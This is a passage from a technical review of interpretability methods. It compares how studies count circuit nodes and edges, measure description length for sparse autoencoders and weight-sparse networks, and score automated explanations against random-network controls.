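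One could instead define an edge as a direct link between two features. The ten transcoder features would then have at most 45 edges, fewer than the 80 of the sparse neurons. But each link combines 768 products, and a feature has some nonzero link to nearly every feature in a later layer's dictionary, which may hold hundreds of thousands of features. Gao and colleagues note that these links are noisy in cross-layer transcoders, so researchers have to select the important ones separately for each prompt. The small number of edges on one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how many links matter over all inputs.

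Edge counts also include weights too small to matter. Gao and colleagues prune nodes, so every nonzero weight between two surviving nodes stays in the circuit, and they say it would be better to prune edges directly. Pruning edges would probably shrink the dense circuits more than the sparse ones and could reduce the factor of 16.

The advantage of weight-sparse training probably isn't only an effect of counting edges, since Drori's smaller circuits were smaller in nodes.

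Networks made sparse after training can give a different result. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights of a trained vision transformer and retrained it to recover accuracy. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang searched for a circuit, a small set of nodes that reproduced the model's own decisions about that class, then compared circuits that did this equally well. The pruned models' circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense model's. But removing the same shares of weights at random would reduce the number of weights in any fixed set of nodes by factors of about 3.3 and 10. The pruned circuits also had slightly more nodes, 15.6–15.9% of the network's total compared with 15.0% for the dense model.

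Counting weights alone would have suggested a large gain in interpretability. Zhang suggests that training with sparse weights can reorganize a computation, whereas pruning only removes weights from an existing one. This would reconcile Zhang's result with Drori's, although nobody has checked by training the same vision model with sparse weights from the start. Reporting a circuit's edges as a share of all the network's nonzero weights would help reveal cases where the weight count is misleading. In Zhang's models, this share didn't fall.

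Two models with the same number of edges can also differ in how many of those edges can be explained. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes a system in which a language model writes a short account of when a single weight matters and then checks it on new text. The system could explain 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models and 5–9% in two dense ones. The average edge is thus easier to explain in a sparse model, though most edges still have no such explanation, and an edge count does not reflect this difference.

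A circuit can have a low unit count without a fitted dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of language models are as sparse a set of features as SAE features. A transcoder circuit with few units therefore needs to be compared with a circuit of the dense model's own neurons.

### Nodes and edges of different sizes

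Two studies that report node counts can define a node differently. Gao and colleagues count a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel as 3 nodes and 2 edges, because they also count the points where it reads and writes as nodes. Under Yan and colleagues' definition, the same circuit has 1 unit and 2 edges. Gao and colleagues also count an attention head's query and key channels separately, although these usually occur in pairs. They write that they should have kept or removed each pair together.

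Edges differ even more. Gao and colleagues count a single weight as an edge, whereas *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) removes links between whole components, such as attention heads and MLPs. In GPT-2 Small, a link from one attention head to the value input of a later one passes through 64 × 768 output weights in the first head and 768 × 64 value weights in the second, or 98,304 in all.

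Reporting edges as a percentage of all possible edges doesn't solve the problem. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits contain 30.9% of the edges between components in Pythia-70M but only 2.8% in Pythia-1.4B. The percentage depends on more than model size, since it is 4.4% for Pythia-410M and 9.1% for the larger Pythia-1B. This is probably because Pythia-1B has fewer layers and attention heads, and so fewer possible edges.

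### Connections a reader has to rule out

The edges inside a circuit are the connections that someone has to explain. Its parts also have connections to the rest of the network. Anyone trying to find the circuit from the weights alone, without prompts from the task, has to rule these out. Gao and colleagues counted all the connections of the main parts in three circuits:

| Circuit | Main parts | All their connections | Connections per part |
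|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41 | 10 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 | 14 |
| Counting brackets | 6 | 283 | 47 |

The string circuit uses 9 of its 41 connections, which leaves 32 to rule out. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without data from the task. They think the bracket circuit would probably be difficult to understand this way, even though it has one fewer part than the circuit for variable types. The number of parts is a poor guide to how hard a circuit is to understand without task data.

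Gao and colleagues count only the edges within a circuit, whereas Yan and colleagues' definition includes all the connections of the selected units. The string circuit would have 9 edges by the first definition and 41 by the second. The ratio between two published edge counts could therefore come entirely from the difference in definitions.

The bracket circuit also leaves out parts that Gao and colleagues judged redundant. Their simplified diagram has only 4 edges, but the omitted parts, 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, have another 1,217 connections. With these parts included, the circuit has 1,500 connections, about as many as a single transcoder feature has in GPT-2 Small. One omitted attention layer mostly amplifies a signal from an earlier layer. Setting its contribution to zero raised the pretraining loss by 0.004 nats, whereas replacing it with a rescaled copy of the earlier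 signal raised it by only 0.0007. This is good evidence that the layer is largely redundant at that point, but Gao and colleagues warn that such rescaling, used freely, can hide superposition.

### Comparing dense and sparse circuits

Counts also matter for claims that two networks use the same circuit, which depend on how many parts the circuits share. Sheng and Fu tested such claims on their transformers, which predict the next command, or tactic, in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Given proofs of p and q, for example, a model may have to prove "(p and q) or r" by choosing the left side and combining the two proofs. Four of the nine tasks need a single rule and five combine several.

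Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of graph. The core circuit contains only attention outputs and MLP neurons, chosen so that the model still predicts the right tactic when everything else is ablated. The extended support graph meets the same criterion but also includes the nodes that read, write and route information. The method for the fixed-loss pruning graph is closest to that of Gao and colleagues. Sheng and Fu ranked the nodes and kept the smallest tested number that met a limit on the loss.

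To compare two models, Sheng and Fu took the ten highest-ranked items from each, A and B, and calculated

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If the models share m of the ten, the overlap is m/(20 − m). For the dense and 75% sparse models, the result depended heavily on the type of item and on how the ranking broke ties:

| Items compared | Problems both models solved | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, ties broken by head number | 0.666 | 0.554 |
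| Attention heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Random groups, weighted by importance | 0.155 | 0.137 |

An overlap of 0.666 means that the models share about eight of their top ten heads, but almost all of this apparent agreement came from how the heads were numbered. Many heads had the same score, and the ranking listed tied heads in numerical order. Both models number their heads in the same way, so the ranking tended to pick the same heads from both. With ties broken at random, the models shared about one head in every two comparisons.

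Sheng and Fu also scored individual weights by their estimated effect on the answer, using models trained from another random starting point. This ranking had no ties at the cutoff. The top ten heads had an overlap of 0.006, compared with 0.005 expected by chance, and the top ten weights did not overlap.

The groups of connections give a less extreme result, but an overlap of 0.163 is hard to interpret without reference points. Two dense models trained from different starting points had an overlap of 0.363, so even networks of the same kind share only about half of their top groups. Repeating the extraction on a single model gave an overlap of about 0.8. In the 75% sparse model, however, random sets of the same size gave 0.75–0.77, so the high overlap is weak evidence that its circuits are repeatable.

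The 75% sparse model may also be unrepresentative. The overlap with the dense model was 0.287 at 25% sparsity, 0.326 at 50% and 0.167 at 90%, compared with random baselines of 0.215, 0.186 and 0.109. Each figure comes from one pair of models, but together they suggest that dense and sparse models share somewhat more structure than the main comparison indicates.

### Which size rankings survived

Rankings by circuit size were more stable than overlaps, as long as the type of graph stayed the same. Extracting the core circuit again didn't change the ranking of the three starting points for reinforcement learning (curriculum, single-rule and combined-proof training). For the other graphs, the ranking was the same whether queries and keys were treated as one node or two, at every loss limit tested.

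Changing the type of graph changed the order of the conditions. The curriculum condition had the smallest core circuits, while the combined-proof condition had the smallest pruning graphs. Changing the loss limit from 0.04 to 0.08 swapped the curriculum and single-rule conditions. Only 30% of the extractions met the 0.04 limit, compared with 63% at 0.08. When no tested circuit met the limit, the procedure kept the one with the lowest loss, so failed searches may explain part of the swap.

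Rankings by sparsity are more relevant to the choice between dense and sparse training. Of the ten possible pairs of the five sparsity levels, all ten had the same order in the extended support graph whether queries and keys were merged or separate, and nine did in the pruning graph. In the remaining pair, the 25% and 90% sparse models used 20.7% and 18.5% of the nodes with merged queries and keys, but nearly equal shares, 17.3% and 17.4%, with separate ones. These results come from only 12 models, and not every sparsity level had the same number.

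Circuits can be hard to read even when their ranking is stable. The core circuits contained between 51% and 78% of the available nodes on average, and the pruning graphs contained more than 40,000 nodes, compared with 12 in the string circuit of Gao and colleagues.

Differences in accuracy can also distort the counts. Sheng and Fu compared a dense model with a 75% sparse model by counting bridge nodes, which belong to the core circuit for a combined proof but to neither of the circuits for its single-rule steps. On the two combined tasks that both models got right at least 99% of the time, the dense model averaged about 3,100 bridge nodes and the sparse model about 4,900. Averaging over all five combined tasks reverses the order, giving about 33,200 for the dense model and 10,900 for the sparse one, because the dense model had more than 50,000 on each of three tasks where its accuracy was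 only 30–54%. The search apparently keeps far more nodes when a model does a task badly.

Sheng and Fu recommend that a study state:

- which graph it reports, with the extraction rule and pruning threshold;
- how it scores parts and breaks ties;
- the random baseline;
- whether queries and keys are separate nodes;
- whether it compares heads, groups of connections or single weights;
- any control experiments that limit the claim.

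A comparison of designed and recovered parts should also define an edge and say whether its count includes connections that leave the circuit.

### Which count answers which question

| Question | Count to use |
|---|---|
| How many parts contribute to one prediction? | Parts active at each token |
| How many parts need a label to explain a behavior? | Circuit nodes or units, across all prompts |
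| How many interactions need an explanation? | Edges between parts of the circuit |
| How hard is the circuit to find without task data? | All connections of the circuit's parts |
| How sparse is the whole network? | Nonzero weights, as a number and a share |

A comparison of designed and recovered parts should count both units and edges, because each count favors a different kind of part. If one method uses fewer of both at the same task loss, the bias in each count matters less. Yan and colleagues got this result when they compared their sparse factors with transcoders, although both of those are recovered decompositions. If the counts disagree, the circuits have to be compared on a common measure, such as the number of bits needed to describe each one.

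## Measuring description length

The usual basis for comparing descriptions in bits is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. It holds that the best model of some data is the one that compresses the data most. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives the usual form, a two-part code:

L(model) + L(data | model).

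L(model) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(data | model) is the number needed to describe the data to someone who already has the model. L(data | model) is large when the model misses patterns in the data, and L(model) is large when the model memorizes the data.

For a decomposition, the data part splits in two:

total = bits for the parts + bits for how each input uses them + bits for what remains unexplained.

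Description length is the amount of information needed to send a layer's activations to someone else. The sender transmits the dictionary of features once. For each token, the sender then transmits which features are active, how strongly, and a correction for the remaining error. Researchers usually leave out the correction and compare only decompositions whose error stays below a fixed limit.

### Sparse autoencoders as codes

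Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied this principle to SAEs. If k of n features are active at a token and each value takes B bits, a simple code takes

k · (B + log₂ n) bits per token,

since it takes log₂ n bits to name a feature. Making k smaller usually requires a larger n to keep the same error, so the code is shortest somewhere between the two extremes. Minimizing k alone would instead lead to an enormous dictionary with one feature active at a time.

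Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2, using 7 bits per value. An SAE with 25,000 features, 65 of them active, takes 1,405 bits per token, whereas sending the layer's 768 activations directly takes 5,376. For the sparse extreme, they imagine a dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, and report 13,993 bits. They multiply the length of the index by 7 to get this figure, but their formula adds 7, which gives about 2,006. The SAE's description is still the shortest, but by much less. The main problem with the extreme dictionary is its size, about 10^602 entries, which the formula leaves out.

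The SAE also has an advantage in this comparison because it explains only 93% of the variance. Suppose the missing 7% is random noise spread evenly over the 768 dimensions. Reducing it to 1% would take another ½ · 768 · log₂ 7 bits, or about 1,080 per token, which is almost as many as the code itself uses.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest SAEs had features that resembled whole digits, while the narrowest had features that resembled small fragments. The SAE with the shortest code was between these in width, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This result is encouraging, but it rests on looking at samples of features from simple images.

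Description length can also show when splitting a feature is worthwhile. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. Encoding them as two features takes 0.938 bits per input. Splitting them into three features (A alone, B alone, and both together) lowers the average number active from 0.20 to 0.19 but takes 0.954 bits, so the split is sparser but gives a longer code. If A and B instead occur together on 5% of inputs, the three features take 0.859 bits, and splitting gives a shorter code.

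These figures come from encoding each feature separately. In the second case, a code based on the joint probabilities would take 0.848 bits with either set of features, because both sets carry the same information. So whether splitting helps depends on the code as well as on the network.

### Parameter decomposition as a code

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* applies the same principle to weights. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, looks for components that are faithful, minimal and simple. Faithful here means that the components add up to the network's weights. Minimal means that each input needs few of them, and simple means that each component has low rank, the number of read-and-write directions it takes to build it. For one input, the description length is

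Σ (log₂ C + α · rank of component c), summed over the active components,

where C is the number of components and α is the number of bits per unit of rank. The log₂ C term penalizes using many components, and the rank term penalizes complicated ones. Faithfulness enters as a separate penalty on the difference between the weights and the sum of the components. Training uses smooth substitutes for the counts and ranks. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, up to a small error.

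The choice of α affects what counts as one component. If α is zero, the shortest description merges everything into a single component, the original network. If α is very large, every component has rank one. In between, merging two rank-one components saves an index whenever both are active but adds unnecessary rank whenever only one is. Bushnaq and colleagues show that, for two components that are active equally often, merging shortens the description if

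α < ½ log₂ C · q / (1 − q),

where q is the share of one component's uses in which the other is also active. With 10,000 components, an α of 8 merges pairs that coincide more than about 55% of the time, and an α of 32 raises the threshold to about 83%. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully and rarely used the merged components, since the individual ones were already fairly interpretable.

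Sharing an index can also shorten the description of activations. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) grouped feature directions into blocks that switch on together, so that a feature can be a small region instead of a single direction. On the vision model DINOv3, blocks gave shorter descriptions than SAEs, and the features typically had two to four dimensions. On artificial data made from known shapes such as circles and spheres, single blocks recovered 93–97% of each shape's variance, versus about 53% for an SAE. This second result shows that blocks work when the data matches their assumptions, as the artificial data did, but it doesn't show that networks store features this way.

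### A worked bit count

This example compares an SAE for a 768-dimensional layer with a weight-sparse network. The SAE has 16,384 features, 32 of them active at each token. The weight-sparse network has one million nonzero weights out of a billion. Both use 8 bits for every number.

| Item | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| SAE: which features are active | log₂(16,384 choose 32) | 330 per token |
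| SAE: their values | 32 × 8 | 256 per token |
| SAE: dictionary | 16,384 × (768 + 768) × 8 | 201 million, once |
| Sparse network: positions of weights | log₂(10⁹ choose 10⁶) | 11.4 million, once |
| Sparse network: values of weights | 10⁶ × 8 | 8 million, once |

"16,384 choose 32" is the number of ways to pick 32 features from 16,384. Naming each feature separately would take 32 × 14 = 448 bits, but their order doesn't matter, which saves 118 bits. In the sparse network, the positions of the nonzero weights take more bits than their values. Together, position and value take about 19.4 bits per nonzero weight, 2.4 times as many as a weight in a dense network.

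The sparse network's description length is 19.4 million bits, about a tenth of the SAE's. This ratio doesn't measure how much simpler the sparse network is, because the two totals describe different things. Someone who receives the sparse network can run it on any text and compute every activation and prediction. With only the SAE's dictionary and codes, they could reconstruct just one layer's activations, with some error, on the tokens the sender encoded. They couldn't tell from the codes how the network computed those activations or what later layers do with them.

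A transcoder comes closer because it describes a step of the computation. However, describing the whole layer with a transcoder of the same size also takes 201 million bits, about five times as many as the MLP it replaces in GPT-2 Small, whose 4.7 million weights take 38 million bits. The description is shorter for a single token, where writing out the 32 active features in full takes about 393,000 bits, roughly 1% of the MLP's total. A transcoder therefore helps someone who wants to understand one prediction at a time.

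### What to fix before comparing

The earlier circuits of ten transcoder features and ten weight-sparse neurons have 15,360 and 80 edges. Writing out the features' weights takes about 122,900 bits. Each neuron takes 69 bits to specify which 8 of 1,536 possible connections it has and 64 bits for their values, so ten neurons take about 1,330 bits. The ratio between the circuits falls from 192 in edges to 92 in bits. But if the reader already has both sets of parts, and each set has 16,384 members, naming ten members takes 118 bits for either circuit. Measuring in bits can therefore reproduce the disagreement between edge counts and unit counts unless the comparison specifies what the reader already has.

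A comparison of description lengths also has to specify what is being described. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that SAEs are designed to give short descriptions of activations, and their own method short descriptions of the weights in use, while researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation. They say that no principled, general measure of computational simplicity exists yet. In their decomposition, about 205 of 10,000 components matter at a typical token, and naming them takes about 1,440 bits. The SAE needs less than a quarter as many, 330, but the decomposition's description covers 24 weight matrices in four layers. To compare designed and recovered parts, a practical choice would be to describe one behavior on a fixed set of prompts and include everything needed to reproduce it in both totals.

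The choice of numerical precision can also favor one side. Storing numbers at 4 bits instead of 8 halves the SAE's dictionary to 101 million bits but shortens the sparse network only from 19.4 to 15.4 million, because the positions of its nonzero weights take as many bits as before. Ayonrinde and colleagues reduce the precision until the error passes a chosen limit, which on the digit images meant about 5 bits per value. The same rule would suit both kinds of decomposition. Using the same precision throughout a network may waste bits, since Bushnaq and colleagues show that rounding errors matter more in components the network uses often. If the damage grows with the square of the rounding error, a component used 100 times as often needs about 3.3 more bits per number.

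Like the choice of pruning target, the amount of error tolerated can reverse a ranking. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares circuits in a language model after ordinary and adversarial training, on the indirect object identification task. At 70% faithfulness, the ordinary model had the smaller circuit. The two tied at 80–85%, and at 95% the adversarially trained model needed 2,000 edges and the ordinary one 16,000. Specifying which of the 32,491 possible edges are in the circuit takes about 10,800 bits for the adversarially trained model and 32,500 for the ordinary one, a threefold difference compared with the eightfold difference in edges.

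The number of tokens determines how much the dictionary adds to each one. Over N tokens, the SAE in the worked example takes

586 + 201 million / N bits per token,

plus any correction. Sending the 768 activations directly at 8 bits takes 6,144. On 10,000 tokens, the SAE takes about 20,700 bits per token and is much longer, while on a million it takes about 790. The two break even at about 36,000 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues and Bushnaq and colleagues leave out the dictionary because it becomes negligible on large datasets. That is reasonable for a description of a whole training set, but a circuit for one narrow task may cover only a few thousand tokens. Leaving out the dictionary would then favor the recovered parts.

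Both totals should use the same kind of code. Prequential coding, an alternative to the two-part code, encodes each piece of data with a model trained only on the earlier pieces. The sender never transmits the model, so nobody has to decide how many bits a weight takes. But the description length depends on how quickly the network learns. Weight-sparse networks need far more compute to reach a given loss, so their descriptions could be much longer for a reason unrelated to how readable their parts are.

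### Why short doesn't mean readable

A sender can describe a layer's activations in far fewer bits than an SAE by transmitting the network once and then only the text, but this description explains nothing. The receiver runs the network on the text to compute the activations exactly. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens, so each takes about 16 bits, and the network takes about a billion bits at 8 bits per weight. Beyond about 1.4 million tokens, this description is shorter than the one using the worked example's SAE, even without counting the SAE's error.

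This is an extreme case of the familiar objection that compression doesn't require understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, discusses the example of a .zip file and replies that even file compression depends on some structure in the data, but that compression alone doesn't determine what someone has understood. An astronomer's compression of the night sky differs from a stenographer's shorthand in how much it helps to predict. For a decomposition, tests on held-out inputs measure this predictive power.

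The shortest accurate code may need parts that mix concepts. If thunder and lightning always occur together in the data, an SAE can represent both with one active feature that points halfway between them, whereas separate features would require two. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, prove that requiring purer features can never reduce the number of active features needed for a given error. In their simplified model, if the best SAE of a given sparsity mixes concepts, any SAE with pure features needs more active features to match its accuracy. In one experiment, an SAE with three features had to represent four concepts. Its features started out nearly pure and rotated into mixtures during training, which lowered the error.

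Mencattini and colleagues measure length by the number of active features rather than in bits, and their strongest results assume that concepts point in perpendicular directions and that features are simple sums of them. Their measure would also treat a feature for "thunderstorm" as a mixture, although such a feature may be readable. Still, their argument shows that the shorter of two accurate descriptions is not always the more readable.

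Shortening the values has also had mixed results. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs and transcoders whose features are either on or off. In the worked example, this would remove all 256 bits for values. The on/off features were easier to explain on average, but the replacement error rose. When Quirke and colleagues weighted features by how often they were active, the ordinary versions scored slightly better. In one layer, an on/off feature was active on more than half of all tokens, while no ordinary feature was active on more than 10%. They suspect that the information from the values moved into these frequent, unreadable features.

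Defenders of description length can reply that a short description is necessary for interpretability, since nobody can read a billion bits. This requirement rules out the trick of sending the network and the text, provided that the bits for the parts are reported separately from the bits per token, because a single average would hide how long the description of the parts is. But a limit on length can only exclude decompositions that are too long to read, and it can't rank the ones that pass.

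Others use length as a tie-breaker. Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend the shorter explanation only when all else is equal, and they separately require that people can understand each feature without considering the others. *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* describes how one dictionary can give several explanations of the same activations with equal sparsity and error, in which case description length can be used to choose between them. Designed and recovered decompositions are unlikely to tie, because they usually differ in loss, error and how readable their parts are.

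Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, treat readability as an additional cost. By their criterion, a shorter decomposition gives a better explanation only if

bits saved in describing the parts ≥ bits added in relating the parts to human concepts.

This is a sensible rule, but nobody can yet measure the right-hand side objectively. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of parts people are likely to find readable, such as sparse ones. If the code ranks parts in the same order as people do, shorter descriptions are guaranteed to be better. But using such a code to compare designed and recovered parts would assume the answer, because a code that gives sparse weights shorter descriptions will give weight-sparse networks better scores whether or not people can read them.

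There is little direct evidence that people find shorter descriptions easier to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares six vision models using heatmaps, which show where in an image a feature is active. Models with more compressible heatmaps tended to score better on three measures of human interpretability, but the correlation was statistically significant for only one of them (p = 0.021), and that result would narrowly miss significance after a standard correction for testing three measures. The study also measures how compressible the heatmaps are, not how many bits it takes to describe the features or the network.

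## Automated interpretability scores

Description length measures only how much there is to read. Automated interpretability scores are the usual way to measure whether a reader can understand it. A language model writes an explanation of a part, and the score is how well this explanation predicts when the part is active or matters. The scoring is automated because an SAE for a single layer can have tens of thousands of features, too many to check by hand. Researchers developed the scores for neurons and SAE features, but the same procedure works for the parts of a designed network.

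### From examples to a score

Researchers first run the network on a large body of text and record where each part is active. They show a language model, the explainer, some passages in which a part is active and ask for a short description, such as "names of months". A second language model, the judge, then uses the description on new passages. The main tests differ in what the judge has to do:

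| Test | The judge's task | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how strongly the part is active at each token | Correlation of 0 |
| Detection | Decide whether a passage activates the part anywhere | 50% |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the highlighted tokens activate the part | 50% |
| Intruder | Find the one passage in five that doesn't activate the part | 20% |

The guessing scores for detection and fuzzing assume equal numbers of active and inactive examples. Simulation takes the most compute and needs a capable judge. Detection takes less compute but, unlike fuzzing, doesn't check which word matters, so a description can pass by getting only the general topic right.

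The intruder test uses no explanation. Paulo and Belrose (2025) introduced it for SAE features in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, because a low score on the other tests can mean either that the part is unreadable or that its explanation is bad. They also doubt that every interpretable part can be described in a sentence. Their judge sees five passages of 32 tokens, four of which activate the part at a similar strength. The fifth is the intruder, and if the judge can reliably pick it out, the other four have something recognizable in common.

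Another approach replaces the explainer and scorer models with labeled data. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) used a standard distance between probability distributions to measure how much a neuron's activations differ between texts about different concepts. SAE features separated the concepts better than neurons did in the two language models tested. Using labeled data removes the explainer's influence, but the result covers only the labeled concepts.

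### How the test can favor one side

The share of text on which a part is active affects how hard the test is. Suppose a feature is active only on years, which occur in one passage in 1,000, and the explainer describes it as active on numbers, which occur in 4% of the other passages. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, this explanation scores

½ (100% + 96%) = 98%.

But only about one in 41 passages with numbers in ordinary text activates the feature. Random inactive passages rarely reveal that a description is too broad, and this leniency raises the scores of rare parts most. Inactive passages that resemble the active ones would be a better test.

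Frequently active parts are hard to test because they can be active somewhere in almost every passage. In the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, a quarter of the activations can be nonzero. If a neuron is active on a quarter of tokens, independently for each token, only about one 32-token passage in 10,000 has no active token. For an average feature of an SAE with 32 of 16,384 features active, 94% of passages have no active token. To test the neuron at all, researchers have to count weak activations as inactive, and their choice of threshold can change its score, though it hardly affects the SAE feature's.

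Scores also depend on how strong the tested activations are. Paulo and Belrose divided each feature's activations into ten groups by strength. Intruder accuracy was up to 20% higher in the strongest group than in the weakest, though even the weakest was well above guessing. They also tried intruders that activated the same feature at a different strength. When the intruder came from the weakest group and the other four passages from the strongest, the judge found the intruder 51% of the time, so the weak activations often looked different from the strong ones. An explanation based only on the strongest examples may therefore describe only part of what a feature responds to. A comparison that tests one network on its strongest activations and the other on activations of all strengths would favor the first network.

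The choice of parts can matter as much as the choice of passages. Most studies sample parts at random and average their scores, so a feature active once in a million tokens counts as much as one active on every second token. When Quirke and colleagues weighted features by their activity instead, their on/off features no longer scored higher than ordinary ones. The weighted average better reflects what someone sees when explaining a prediction, because they mostly encounter frequently active features.

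The average score also depends on whether it includes dead features, which are never or almost never active. If 40% of a dictionary's features are dead and the live ones average 0.90, the overall average is 0.90 without the dead features and 0.74 with them counted at the guessing level of 0.5. Many neurons in weight-sparse transformers also stop working during training. Leaving dead parts out of both networks' averages is reasonable, since they need no explanation, but a comparison should report how many there are.

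The judge's ability changes the scores too. In the intruder test, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was right only 27% of the time, barely better than guessing. Its scores for individual features correlated at 0.58–0.65 with those of four stronger models, while the stronger models' scores correlated at 0.85–0.91 with one another. Paulo and Belrose also tried a much smaller model that only measures how similar passages are, and its results were close to guessing except on the strongest activations. They suspect that it gave too little weight to the highlighted token. A weak judge will probably miss complicated patterns more often than simple ones, so it would give higher scores to the network with more parts that respond to a single word.

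### Random networks and random dictionaries

Single-word features are probably also why an untrained network can get a high score. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted SAEs to the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same after replacing each weight with a random number, drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained weight matrix. In other versions, they kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) or used Pythia's weights from before training. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and test the explanations.

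In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. The gap between the two versions was larger in the smallest models. Fitting the SAEs to ten times as much text gave similar results in the rechecked models, and so did changing the dictionary size.

The scores weren't high for just any input. In another version, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave the network fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different vector every time. The scores fell almost to the guessing level. A random network that receives ordinary embeddings still gets the same vector each time a word occurs, and random layers don't erase this regularity. If an input is a sum of a few feature directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

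Wx = (WD)z,

which is a sum of the same few features with new directions. An SAE can therefore find a feature for a particular word in a network that has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens:

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t),

where p(t) is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token t in its strongest examples. H is zero for a feature that responds to one token and log 8 for one that responds equally to eight. In the randomized networks, H was generally low and didn't rise in later layers. Typical features there responded to "trainers", "papers" or "tasks". In the trained networks, H rose with depth. One feature in layer 8 of the largest model responded to several words in phrases about economic development.

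In the randomized networks, features with a high H, meaning those that responded to many tokens, tended to have low scores, but in the trained network some high-H features also had high scores. The average score hides this difference, so a comparison would be more informative if it reported scores separately for low-H and high-H features.

The explanations could still be accurate despite these results. For example, a feature that responds only to "papers" is readable and can be explained accurately. The score measures whether a part has a recognizable pattern, not whether the network had to learn anything to produce it. Heap and colleagues write that their results don't imply that SAEs miss the learned features of trained networks.

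Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random instead. The first control froze the decoder directions at their random starting values. The second, called "soft-frozen", let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting direction at or above 0.8. The third kept the encoder's directions random, which largely determine when each feature is active.

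Each of these SAEs had 73,728 features, with about 160 active per token, and was fitted to a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. For each of 200 live features, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from up to 15 passages, then used it to classify 100 other passages, half of which activated the feature. The average score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.87 or 0.88 for the soft-frozen one (the paper gives both). At most about 1% of the features in any version were dead, so dead features hardly affected the comparison. The scores come from a single training run.

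Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high score doesn't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. This is right, but the soft-frozen SAE is less random than it sounds. Its encoder trained freely, and the score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The decoder directions could also learn, since a cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction allows a turn of 37 degrees. After that turn, a decoder direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction that was perpendicular to it at the start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is about 29 times what chance would give.

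The random encoder is the stricter control for an explanation score, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. The scores can therefore distinguish a trained SAE from one whose activation patterns are mostly random, though 30% is still a lot for features with untrained directions.

On other tests, the controls scored close to the trained SAEs but usually lower. One test predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from the single best feature. Trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls in 21 of 30 comparisons. Another test checks whether swapping features can change one fact about a city without changing others. Trained SAEs were significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons.

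Guide Labs cites this study as a reason to design networks to be interpretable from the start. Adebayo (2024), the company's chief executive, argues in the essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (last edited in March 2026) that SAE explanations look convincing but "are often not grounded in what the model learned". The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment on SAEs, and they didn't try the controls on transcoders. The criticism also applies to networks designed to be interpretable when their developers use the same kind of score as evidence.

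### A control for designed networks

The closest match to Heap and colleagues' control is an untrained network with the same constraint as the trained one. For a weight-sparse transformer, researchers would draw random weights, keep as many nonzero weights in each matrix as the trained network has, and apply the same limit on activations.

An untrained network with sparse weights could score surprisingly well. Suppose it has 2,048 residual channels, a vocabulary of about 2,000 tokens, and one nonzero embedding weight in a thousand. Each token then writes to about two channels, and each channel receives about two tokens. A first-layer neuron that reads from four channels responds to roughly eight tokens, and a language model could explain the neuron by listing them. The sparsity constraint would therefore produce explainable neurons in the first layer without any training. Later layers would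 mix the tokens more, so researchers should report this control's scores by layer.

An untrained network differs from a trained one in both the positions and the values of its nonzero weights. To separate these effects, researchers could keep the trained positions and shuffle the values within each matrix. If the scores stayed high, they would come mainly from the positions. A control closer to the frozen SAEs would fix random positions before training and let the network learn only the values. This network could do some of the task, so it would show whether learning the positions makes the parts more readable than sparsity alone does.

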